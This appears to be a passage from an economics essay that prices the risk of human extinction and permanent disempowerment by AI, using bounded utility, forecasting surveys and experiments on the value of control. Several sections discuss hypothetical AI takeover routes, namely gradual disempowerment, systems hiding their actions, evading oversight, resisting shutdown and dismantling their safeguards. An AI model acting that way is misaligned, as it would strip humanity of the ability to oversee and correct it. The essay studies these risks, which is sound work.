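A bound changes the answer most when the probability of extinction is tiny. Without one, CRRA utility would justify giving up nearly everything to deflect even Nordhaus's asteroid, which has a probability of 10^(−20). With a floor and η = 2, people would give up a share w = qλ/(1 + qλ) of a year's consumption, where q is the probability of extinction that year and λ is the price of extinction in years of consumption. Willingness to pay therefore reaches a given share w when q = w/[λ(1 − w)].

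| Share of a year's consumption | λ = 10 | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% ($60 per American) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% ($600) | 1 in 990 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 99,000 |
| 10% ($6,000) | 1 in 90 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 9,000 |

A λ of 10 is very low as the price of a life, but it also describes someone with a λ of 100 who spreads the payment for removing a ten-year risk over those ten years.

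The bound's effect fades gradually as the risk rises. With a λ of 100, avoiding a risk of 1 in a billion is worth less than a cent per person, while avoiding a risk of 1 in 100 is worth half of a year's consumption. In the second case the bound still halves the sacrifice, but it no longer justifies doing nothing.

Weitzman compared two dangers that fall on different parts of this scale. He put the probability that the world warms by more than 20°C within about two centuries very roughly at 1%. He considered this about 10,000 times as likely as a strike by an asteroid of the size that hits Earth once in 100 million years. But his figures imply a ratio of 5,000, since the chance of such a strike within 200 years is 2 in a million. Spread evenly over that period, the climate risk is 1 in 20,000 a year. With a λ of 100, the average American would pay about $300 a year to remove it, and six cents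 a year to remove the asteroid risk.

### Estimates of the risk from AI

The newest forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers.

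| AI progress before 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These probabilities also cover catastrophes short of extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived, and that people live in scattered places that depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% probability to a catastrophe of this size by 2100 and 3% to extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The superforecasters' medians were 2.1% and 0.38%. If the experts' ratio of four to one still holds, the 2026 answers imply an extinction risk of about 0.5% with slow progress and 2.5% with rapid progress.

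Growiec and Prettner cite a similar figure from Metaculus, a forecasting website. In March 2026, its users' mean forecast for human extinction by 2100 was 5%, with AI accounting for about three of those percentage points.

Surveys of AI researchers usually combine extinction with disempowerment. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conducted the best-known one, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioning 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. About half of them estimated the probability that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Another group, asked about the next 100 years, also gave a median of 5%.

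The next table converts each of these risks to an annual risk by spreading it evenly over its period. The last two columns show what people would give up each year to eliminate that year's risk.

| Risk | Average yearly probability | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| Weitzman's climate catastrophe | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Extinction by AI, 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters, 2022) | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5% | 5% |
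| Extinction by AI, 3% by 2100 (Metaculus, 2026) | 1 in 2,500 | 4% | 29% |
| Extinction or disempowerment by AI, 5% in 100 years (researchers, 2023) | 1 in 2,000 | 5% | 33% |

Even the superforecasters' estimate is about 5,000 times the asteroid risk. At a λ of 100, removing a risk that large would be worth roughly $100 billion a year to the United States. The risk may also come mostly in a short period. If the whole 3% in the Metaculus forecast fell within ten years, the yearly risk would be about 0.3%, and people with a λ of 100 would give up 23% of consumption in each of those years to remove it.

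### Why the estimates are unreliable

The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton puts the danger at between 10% and 20%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), but says that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for ignoring these guesses, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that putting a percentage on speculation makes it look like knowledge. They accept that clear evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late to be useful, but say that governments have to set priorities and are right to spend little time on the risk of an alien invasion.

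The probability of extinction is harder to estimate for AI than for asteroids. Astronomers can count craters and track orbits, but there is no record of earlier species that built advanced AI. Forecasters have to rely on judgement, which is sensitive to how a question is worded. The 2023 survey randomly assigned respondents to three versions of the extinction question. One version asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". This cannot be more probable than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances of any kind, yet the median estimate was 10% for the narrower question and 5% for the general one.

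The answer format can matter far more. In an experiment connected with the 2022 tournament, some members of the public first learned the odds of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. Katja Grace, who led the survey of researchers, doubts that her respondents made a mistake of this size. She argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that someone who meant 0.0001% but wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers. This is good evidence that the respondents meant what they wrote, though it doesn't show that they were right.

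Answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience of a talk at Harvard. Before the talk, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. People who attend such a talk are probably more worried than most, and the question differed slightly, so the gap is weak evidence about the risk itself.

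Selection is less of a problem in the 2023 survey. About 15% of the people invited took part, but the invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median of 5%. A more serious problem is that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction. AI Impacts suspects the share may be low, because some respondents wrote about other outcomes and AI researchers often seem more worried about those.

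### What an uncertain probability does to the expected loss

If the loss from extinction has a fixed upper limit, uncertainty about the probability of extinction can't make the expected loss infinite. Uncertainty does so in Weitzman's model because the unknown parameter determines how far consumption might fall, and ever deeper falls cause ever greater harm. An unknown probability of extinction only determines how likely one fixed loss is. Its mean must lie between 0 and 1, so the expected loss can never exceed the loss from certain extinction.

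Only the mean matters for the expected loss. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the risk is 1 in a million, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is really 5%. The mean is

0.9 × 10^(−6) + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0050009

or about 0.5%. Almost all of it comes from the view this person considers unlikely. With a λ of 100, they should give up a third of a year's consumption to remove the risk, just as they would if they knew that it was exactly 0.5%. If they acted only on the view they find most plausible, they would give up 0.01%.

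For the same reason, the median of a survey can be a poor guide. A government that thought each researcher in the 2023 survey equally likely to be right should use the mean of 16.2%, not the median of 5%. It might have good reasons to trust some researchers more than others, in which case it should use a weighted mean.

The spread of beliefs does affect the value of research. Suppose removing the risk costs 10% of a year's consumption. The person with mixed beliefs should pay, since that is less than a third. If a study could first establish which view is correct, they would have a 90% chance of learning that they could keep the money. An equally worried person who already knew the risk was 0.5% would gain nothing from the study.

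Uncertainty about the size of the loss is more dangerous than uncertainty about q. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the average loss if it happens, and notes that this requires a finite average. If someone gives a 90% probability to a λ of 100 and 10% to a λ of 1 million, the mean λ is about 100,000. If their beliefs about λ have no upper limit and a fat enough tail, the mean is infinite. A bound therefore has to cover every value of λ that a person takes seriously, but their beliefs about q need no such restriction.

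This answers part of the sceptics' case. If a probability of 5% rests on weak evidence, people should give it less weight, but that weakness doesn't support a probability of 1 in a million. With a λ of 100, the risk is worth less than 1% of consumption only if the 5% view gets a weight below about 1 in 500. Weitzman similarly complained that users of climate models often treated small, imprecise probabilities as exactly zero.

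The same rule doesn't force governments to prepare for alien invasions. If the view that invasion has a 5% probability deserves a weight of 1 in a million, it adds 1 in 20 million to the mean, far below every threshold in the first table. Sceptics can reasonably give the 5% view about AI less than the 10% weight in the example, but they need a positive reason to go below 1 in 500 when many people who build the technology hold that view.

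Sceptics have a stronger argument about precision. If we cannot tell from the evidence whether the risk is 0.05% or 5%, we cannot tell whether a person with a λ of 100 should give up 5% or 83% of a year's consumption.

### Total risk and the change a policy brings

So far, w has been the value of removing a risk completely. A real policy might lower the probability of extinction from q₀ to q₁. The same reasoning then gives the same formula for w, except that q becomes

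(q₀ − q₁)/(1 − q₁)

When both probabilities are small, this nearly equals their difference. A policy's value therefore depends on how much it changes the risk, and the total risk hardly matters except as an upper limit on that change.

For example, suppose the total risk is 10% and a policy lowers it by 1 in a million. With a λ of 100, the policy is worth about $7 per American. If the total risk is 0.1% and another policy halves it, that policy is worth about $2,900 per American. Someone who compared only the total risks would fund the less valuable policy.

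The cap also matters more when a policy changes the risk only slightly. If a policy removes a large risk, w approaches 100% whatever the cap is, but for a tiny change w is close to the change multiplied by λ, so a tenfold increase in λ makes the policy almost ten times as valuable. Someone who accepts that the risk of extinction is 10% still needs to know λ to decide whether a programme that reduces it slightly is worth funding.

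How well a policy works may also depend on how large the risk is. In the mixed-belief example, a policy that removes a tenth of the risk under either view lowers the mean by 0.05 percentage points. But if the risk is really 5%, that may be because AI is very hard to control, in which case the policy may work badly. If it removes half of the risk when the risk is 1 in a million, but only a hundredth when the risk is 5%, it lowers the mean by about 0.005 percentage points. With a λ of 100, the reduction is worth about 0.5% of a year's consumption instead of 5%.

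The eight-point gap between the 2% and 10% forecasts for 2100 is not the effect of a law that slows AI down, because no law would be certain to make rapid progress slow. Suppose a law made slow progress ten percentage points more likely, and that the two forecasts correctly describe the effect of speed. The probability of a catastrophe would then fall by 0.8 percentage points. If extinction is a quarter as likely as catastrophe, its probability would fall by 0.2 points. If people pay over 40 years, a λ of 100 for one year becomes 2.5, and that reduction in extinction risk is worth about 0.5% of consumption a year.

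Such a law would also have drawbacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026), the same panel's forecasts of AI's benefits included a ten-year jump in life expectancy. Suppose everyone would gain those ten years if progress were rapid and nobody would if it were slow. Making slow progress ten percentage points more likely would then reduce each person's life expectancy by one year. For someone with 40 years left, cutting extinction risk by 0.2 percentage points would add about a month. Preventing smaller catastrophes could add at most another three months.

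On these assumptions, the law would do more harm than good to people alive today. It looks much better if slower progress only delays the medical gains, or if future generations count. A measure that made AI safer without slowing it would avoid this harm.

The total risk is the right number for one important decision, whether to build a dangerous kind of AI at all. If nobody builds it, the risk from it is zero, so building it raises the probability of extinction by the total risk.

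### What could settle the disagreement

Forecasters' past accuracy has not yet shown whose estimates to trust. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress. They gave a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal performance that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, while experts gave it 8.6%. But across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-term risks.

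More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including some about how advanced AI has become. The experts' forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high with rapid progress as with slow, so knowing the speed would remove one large source of disagreement, although it would not show what very capable AI does once it exists.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) suggests where to look for that evidence. Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their beliefs, without asking for probabilities, and found two broad camps. One sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other as an agent that they may not be able to control. Overall, 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, 35% that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and 51% that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives for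 self-preservation and control.

The less worried experts also knew less about AI safety research, but this doesn't prove them wrong, because people who are already worried are more likely to study the subject. The experts' beliefs about goals and off switches are easier to test than a probability of extinction. Axios lists abilities that AI would need to improve greatly before it could cause such a catastrophe, including long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. If systems became much better at long-term planning and still accepted correction in many settings, people who put the risk at 5% should lower their estimates. If systems often resisted correction, an estimate of 1 in a million would be hard to defend. However, a system that is good at hiding its actions might only appear to accept correction.

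No one can directly test whether AI would cause human extinction. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) add that even indirect experiments usually require powerful AI, so they increase the risk if it is real. They therefore asked what a theoretical model would need to test the argument that almost any goal becomes deadly if a powerful enough AI pursues it to the extreme. The model would have to let the AI take apart almost anything in its environment, including the safeguards that restrict it. It could not treat "human" or "harm" as simple labels, because part of the argument is that people cannot define such concepts precisely. Experts would also have to be able to work out the AI's best strategy. Each requirement makes the model more complex, and Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the danger even if it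 exists.

Evidence about particular policies may be easier to obtain. The Forecasting Research Institute could ask its panel for the probability of extinction with and without a specific measure, such as mandatory safety tests, and for the measure's effects on events that will occur by 2030. Once their outcomes are known, the forecasts for 2030 would show who understood the measure best. Agreement about the measure's effects could matter more than agreement about the total risk. Suppose one person puts the risk at 5% and another at 0.05%, and both expect the measure to cut it by a tenth. With a λ of 100, the first would give up about 34% of a year's consumption for the measure and the second about 0.5%, so both should support it if it costs 0.1%.

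## Whether either reply can value permanent disempowerment

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of 5% covered extinction and permanent disempowerment together. Pricing that 5% risk requires knowing whether the two outcomes are equally bad. Extinction kills everyone, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is at least a starting point. Permanent disempowerment might kill nobody, and people might even be richer than they are today.

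### What humanity would lose

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and of any realistic way to regain it. People can therefore hand a great deal of authority to machines without being disempowered, as long as they can still take it back.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes control at this scale as humanity's "collective capacity to set and reset goals". Humanity has no central authority and no explicit objectives, so its goals emerge from culture, markets and competition between ideas. It could lose control through many small delegations, each reasonable, without a single decisive defeat.

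In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Under domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Under incapacitation, people lose the ability to build good lives, for instance because they cannot get food or form social ties. Under disenfranchisement, humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation. Permanent disempowerment, as defined above, requires only disenfranchisement, so people could be permanently disempowered and still live well from day to day. Bales mostly leaves open how bad each form is, but notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from a democracy losing it.

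In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses a broader category. He says humanity loses its potential when it gets locked into a bad set of futures, which include extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia "with little or no value". Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly define existential risk as the risk of extinction or of "an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare". In their conference slides, such a catastrophe reduces global welfare to about zero.

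Disempowerment that leaves people miserable fits both Ord's definition and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. If people remain comfortable, welfare stays well above zero, so the outcome falls outside Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. It may still fit Ord's definition, depending on how much better the future could otherwise have been.

### How it could happen without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that the economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well today because all three depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it, so the economy mostly consists of people producing things for other people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Ideas need human followers, so an ideology that destroys its followers tends to disappear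 with them.

AI could end this dependence gradually. If it does most work better and more cheaply than people, wages fall and people lose power as consumers. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Governments come to rely on taxes on AI profits, and automating the police and armies removes the people who might refuse an order. AI systems produce a growing share of culture and eventually consume much of it too.

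Solving the problem in one area can worsen it in another. If the state taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. This can happen without any AI system planning a takeover or even disobeying its instructions.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people stay wealthy but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Absolute disempowerment could end in extinction, in which case a VSL would apply after all.

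Humans might lose influence even before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but the assistants change the values the teams' work expresses, important work could drift away from human values while humans still nominally do it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for taking uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. In one of them, people also hand over decisions and never challenge the systems that make them. Kulveit and colleagues do address resistance, expecting competitors to displace anyone who holds out and companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail everywhere or that disempowerment would be permanent.

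### Why both replies miss the loss

A value-of-life cap multiplies a probability of death by a price. If nobody dies, the loss is zero.

A bounded utility function of consumption can even turn the loss into a gain. With η = 2 and λ = 100, Weitzman's utility function is

U(C) = 101 − 1/C

Today's consumption is 1, so utility is 100 today and 0 after death. If people permanently lost control but consumed ten times as much, utility would be 100.9. An analyst who used this function would recommend paying a little to bring about the loss of control. Millner's HARA function and unbounded CRRA utility also rank this outcome above today's. Moving the bound doesn't change this ranking, because all three functions depend only on consumption.

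Utility therefore has to depend on control as well. A simple way to do this is to multiply it by a number k, which is 1 while humanity has control and lower afterwards:

U(C, k) = k(101 − 1/C)

Suppose that losing control halves utility, so k falls to 0.5, while consumption stays the same. A 10% chance of this reduces expected utility by 5 units. Substituting 5 for qλ in the formula w = qλ/(1 + qλ) gives 5/6, so removing the risk is worth about 83% of the period's consumption. The answer is still 83% if people would consume ten times as much after losing control.

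The halving is an assumption. The table shows how the result changes with the share of utility people lose, for payment within a single year and for payment over 40 years (λ = 2.5).

| Share of utility lost with control | Given up in a single year to remove a 10% risk | Given up each year for 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 50% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 71% | 6% |
| 50% | 83% | 11% |
| 100% (as bad as death) | 91% | 20% |

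The choice of period also affects whether wealth can make up for lost control. In the single-year version, tenfold consumption raises utility by only 0.9%, so losing control is worse overall if it takes away more than about 1% of people's utility. But that version compares one year of riches with the loss of a whole life, and permanent disempowerment might bring permanent riches. Over 40 years, utility is 3.5 − 1/C, and tenfold consumption raises it from 2.5 to 3.4. Losing control then has to take away more than 26% of utility to outweigh the gain, or 29% if consumption becomes unlimited.

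### Evidence on what control is worth

Economists have measured how much people will pay to make a decision themselves. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) describes an experiment in which one participant could keep the right to run a project or delegate it to another. Whoever ran the project chose between two versions of it and decided how much costly effort to put in, which determined its chance of success. The first participant stated the minimum effort the other would have to put in for them to delegate. At that level, keeping the right and delegating it were equally attractive.

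Each option was in effect a lottery with known prizes and odds. The same participants later put a price on these lotteries, with no mention of who had made the decision. On average, they valued the lotteries from delegating 16.7% more than those from keeping control, so they had been giving up money to stay in charge. The effect appeared in all ten versions of the game and grew with the stakes.

*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports similar experiments in France and Japan on why people value decision rights. A desire for self-reliance had a significant effect, but a desire for power or for independence from others did not. Someone who mainly wants to rely on their own judgement might still be able to do so in daily life even if humanity no longer controlled civilisation.

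Research on elections comes closer to measuring the value of collective control. In *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023) asked roughly 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States to compare pairs of imaginary societies. The societies varied randomly in whether they had free elections, the respondent's own income, and four other features, such as public health insurance. The average American needed extra income equal to 219% of the national average to accept a society without free elections.

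If an American's consumption rose by 219%, utility would rise by 1 − 1/3.19, or about 0.69. A life is worth 2.5 on the 40-year scale, so elections would be worth about 27% of a life. But the experiment only offered incomes between 0.8 and 1.25 times the average, and the 219% is a linear extrapolation far beyond that range. At the marginal utility of today's income, 219% of average consumption is worth about 2.19 units of utility, or 88% of the value of a life. If elections are worth that much and η = 2, no amount of money could make up for losing them, because even unlimited consumption adds only one unit.

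The next table applies both calculations to the laboratory result and to elections. The figure for China comes from *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026), a later study by the same economists.

| What people would give up | Extra income they require | Share of a life's value if income really rises this much | Share if the figure extends a straight line |
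|---|---|---|---|
| A decision in the laboratory | 17% | 6% | 7% |
| Free elections, China | 25% | 8% | 10% |
| Free elections, Brazil | 168% | 25% | 67% |
| Free elections, United States | 219% | 27% | 88% |
| Free elections, France | 236% | 28% | 95% |

The highest figures are hard to believe. Respondents probably paid less attention to modest differences in income than to a statement that a society had no elections, which would inflate the estimated value of elections. A higher VSL also lowers every share. With the official American VSL, which corresponds to a λ of about 235, the US figures fall to 12% and 37%.

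Willingness to pay does not depend on λ here, because the survey measures the value of elections directly in income. Removing a 10% risk of permanently losing free elections is worth 6% of an American's consumption each year by one calculation and 18% by the other, compared with 11% under the assumed halving.

These prices vary by country. In the later study, which covered eight countries, the price of free elections ranged from a quarter of average income in China to twice the average in the United States. (Elsewhere, the paper gives these figures as about a third and about three times.) Differences between countries accounted for over half of the explained variation in how much individuals valued elections, compared with about a quarter for income and safety. Respondents in Singapore valued safety most, while those in China and India put income first and safety second. Many of these respondents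 might accept rule by AI if it made them safe and rich.

On the other hand, the presence of elections affected people's choices about equally at every income level, while extra income mattered less to those who already had more. Richer people would therefore need more money to give up elections. If the same is true of control in general, an AI boom would make people demand more money to give it up.

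Studies of well-being support the value of personal freedom. Aalto University's *Having autonomy in your life is more important in wealthier countries* reports that, among nearly 100,000 people in 66 countries, those who felt more control over how their lives turned out were happier and more satisfied, especially in richer and more individualistic countries. Fischer and Boer (2011), in *What Is More Important for National Well-Being*, combined data on 420,599 people in 63 societies and found that individualism predicted psychological health, anxiety and stress more consistently than wealth did. These are correlations, and being happier may make people feel more in control.

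All this evidence concerns individuals who gain or lose control relative to other people. Elections determine which humans govern, and a country that loses elections can regain them. None of these studies measured what people would pay to keep humanity as a whole in charge. Researchers could adapt the experiments by offering imaginary societies in which AI systems govern well and humans can never regain control.

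### The case for a comfortable disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) puts the opposing view most fully, arguing that nearly everyone is already powerless. An ordinary person cannot influence the economy, the direction of science or the spread of new technologies, and one vote almost never changes an election. Yet most people are reasonably happy, because they find meaning in family, friends, work and hobbies. On this view, they have little reason to care whether the distant decision-makers are bankers and officials or AI systems.

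A disempowered person might gain a great deal. Work could become optional, and medicine could become far better. European aristocrats lost most of their power after the industrial revolution, but their descendants live longer and more comfortably than they did. Keeping humans alive would also take very little of an advanced AI civilisation's resources, and some AI systems might do it out of charity, curiosity or respect for property.

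The essay limits this optimism to a world with many AI systems. A single dominant system that did not care about people would have no reason to leave them anything. Even among many systems, intense competition could gradually displace people.

Kulveit and colleagues' main argument also responds to the claim that individuals are already powerless. An individual can have almost no influence and still benefit from the influence people have collectively. Any one worker is replaceable, but an economy that needs workers has to keep them alive, healthy and willing to work. Similarly, voters together can remove a government even though a single voter hardly matters. The aristocrats' descendants also remained citizens of societies that needed people, so their comfort is weak evidence of what life would be like in a society that needs nobody.

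David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because they needed them to work and fight.

Oil states are a test of this claim. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI, lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries that live on oil revenue instead of their citizens' labour, and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens have little say in government but are far from destitute. A state that does not depend on its people's taxes can evidently still keep them comfortable. But even these governments need human soldiers and officials, and an automated state would not.

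If future people were satisfied with life after disempowerment, that would be weak evidence that they had lost little. Culture shapes what people want, and Bales notes that AI systems could exercise power by influencing human beliefs and preferences. People who grew up without control might not miss it, and surveys of their satisfaction would not show what they could otherwise have had.

The comfortable future also involves a loss that people would not notice in everyday life. Kulveit and colleagues write that even if quality of life did not fall, humanity would lose an enormous amount of potential, because it could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. It might also lose the chance to correct moral mistakes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of AI systems trained in the 1960s, whose moral defects many people at the time would not have noticed.

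*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that permanent disempowerment would be a disaster even though people would probably live well, because AI would take almost all of the roughly four billion galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could reach. If humanity kept a billionth of them, it would have about four galaxies. How bad this loss would be depends on whether the value of the future has an upper limit.

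Suppose the reachable universe could support 10^30 human lives and humanity keeps enough resources for 10^21, a billionth of the total. If value rises in proportion to the number of lives, this is almost as bad as extinction. If value instead has a ceiling and reaches half of it at 10^11 lives, humanity loses only about one part in 10 billion of the possible value. But if the full future would contain only 10^16 lives, keeping a billionth leaves 10 million, and nearly all the value is lost even with the ceiling.

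Some commenters on that essay doubt that the comfortable outcome is stable. One argues that AI systems would let people die out if they valued them slightly less, and would share real power with them if they valued them slightly more. Another compares humanity asking for a little sunlight to a stranger asking a billionaire for a few dollars, which the billionaire could easily afford but does not give. Others reply that people spend money to preserve endangered species, and that a similar share of an AI civilisation's resources would be enough to keep humanity alive.

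This disagreement affects how large a loss disempowerment would be, even for someone who places no value on control itself. If comfortable disempowerment had a 20% chance of ending in everyone's early death, the expected loss would be about 20% of the value of people's lives. Bales gives a reason to expect some added danger, since people who want humanity to survive make many of today's important decisions.

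### Outcomes worse than death

Disempowered people might also live in conditions worse than death. Weitzman's utility function cannot represent this, because death is the worst outcome it allows. The cap limits how much people lose by dying, but not how much they could lose by being kept alive in misery. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's description of welfare falling to about zero also leaves out such outcomes.

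To include them, an analyst has to choose another bound. If the worst possible outcome has a utility of −B, the loss from it is λ + B, which replaces λ in the formula for willingness to pay. The table uses η = 2, λ = 100 and payment within a single year.

| B | Loss compared with death | Given up to remove a 0.1% risk | Given up to remove a 1-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no worse than death) | Equal | 9% | 0.01% |
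| 100 | 2 times | 17% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 101 times | 91% | 1% |
| 1 million | About 10,000 times | 99.9% | 50% |

Without a lower bound on utility, a tiny chance of a bad enough outcome would again justify giving up almost everything. That is a reason to want a bound, but it does not show where the bound should be. The VSL does not show this either, because it only compares life with death.

Limits on human experience could provide a better justification. A nervous system can presumably produce only so much pain at once, and lives are finite. Suppose a year of the worst suffering cancels out ten good years. A good year is worth 2.5 when λ is 100, so 40 years of such suffering give a B of 1,000. The ten-to-one ratio is invented, but researchers could look for a better one. Health economists already ask people to compare severe illness with death, and some respondents rate the worst conditions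 as worse than dying.

The limit on duration is less secure, because the technology that might extend good lives could also extend bad ones. If the suffering lasted 1,000 years, B would be 25,000. Even with a bound on each life, the total is unbounded if the number of victims can grow without limit. Separate bounds on the total value of good and bad lives have the drawbacks that Moorhouse and MacAskill point out.

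*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that such outcomes are unlikely once AI is fully mature. Farm animals suffer because people get something from them, but a superintelligent AI would have no use for humans and so no reason to create conditions that harm them. This argument does not cover a long transition in which people are still useful. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems might manipulate people to exploit their energy, or use them as a resource in cultural conflicts they barely understand.

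They also point out that the worst regimes and ideologies of the past depended on human supporters, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. An automated state or an ideology spread by AI might not have that weakness. This doesn't show how likely such an outcome is, but even a low probability could matter. With a B of 1,000, the outcome is 11 times as bad as death, so if it were a tenth as likely as extinction, it would add slightly more to the expected loss than extinction would.
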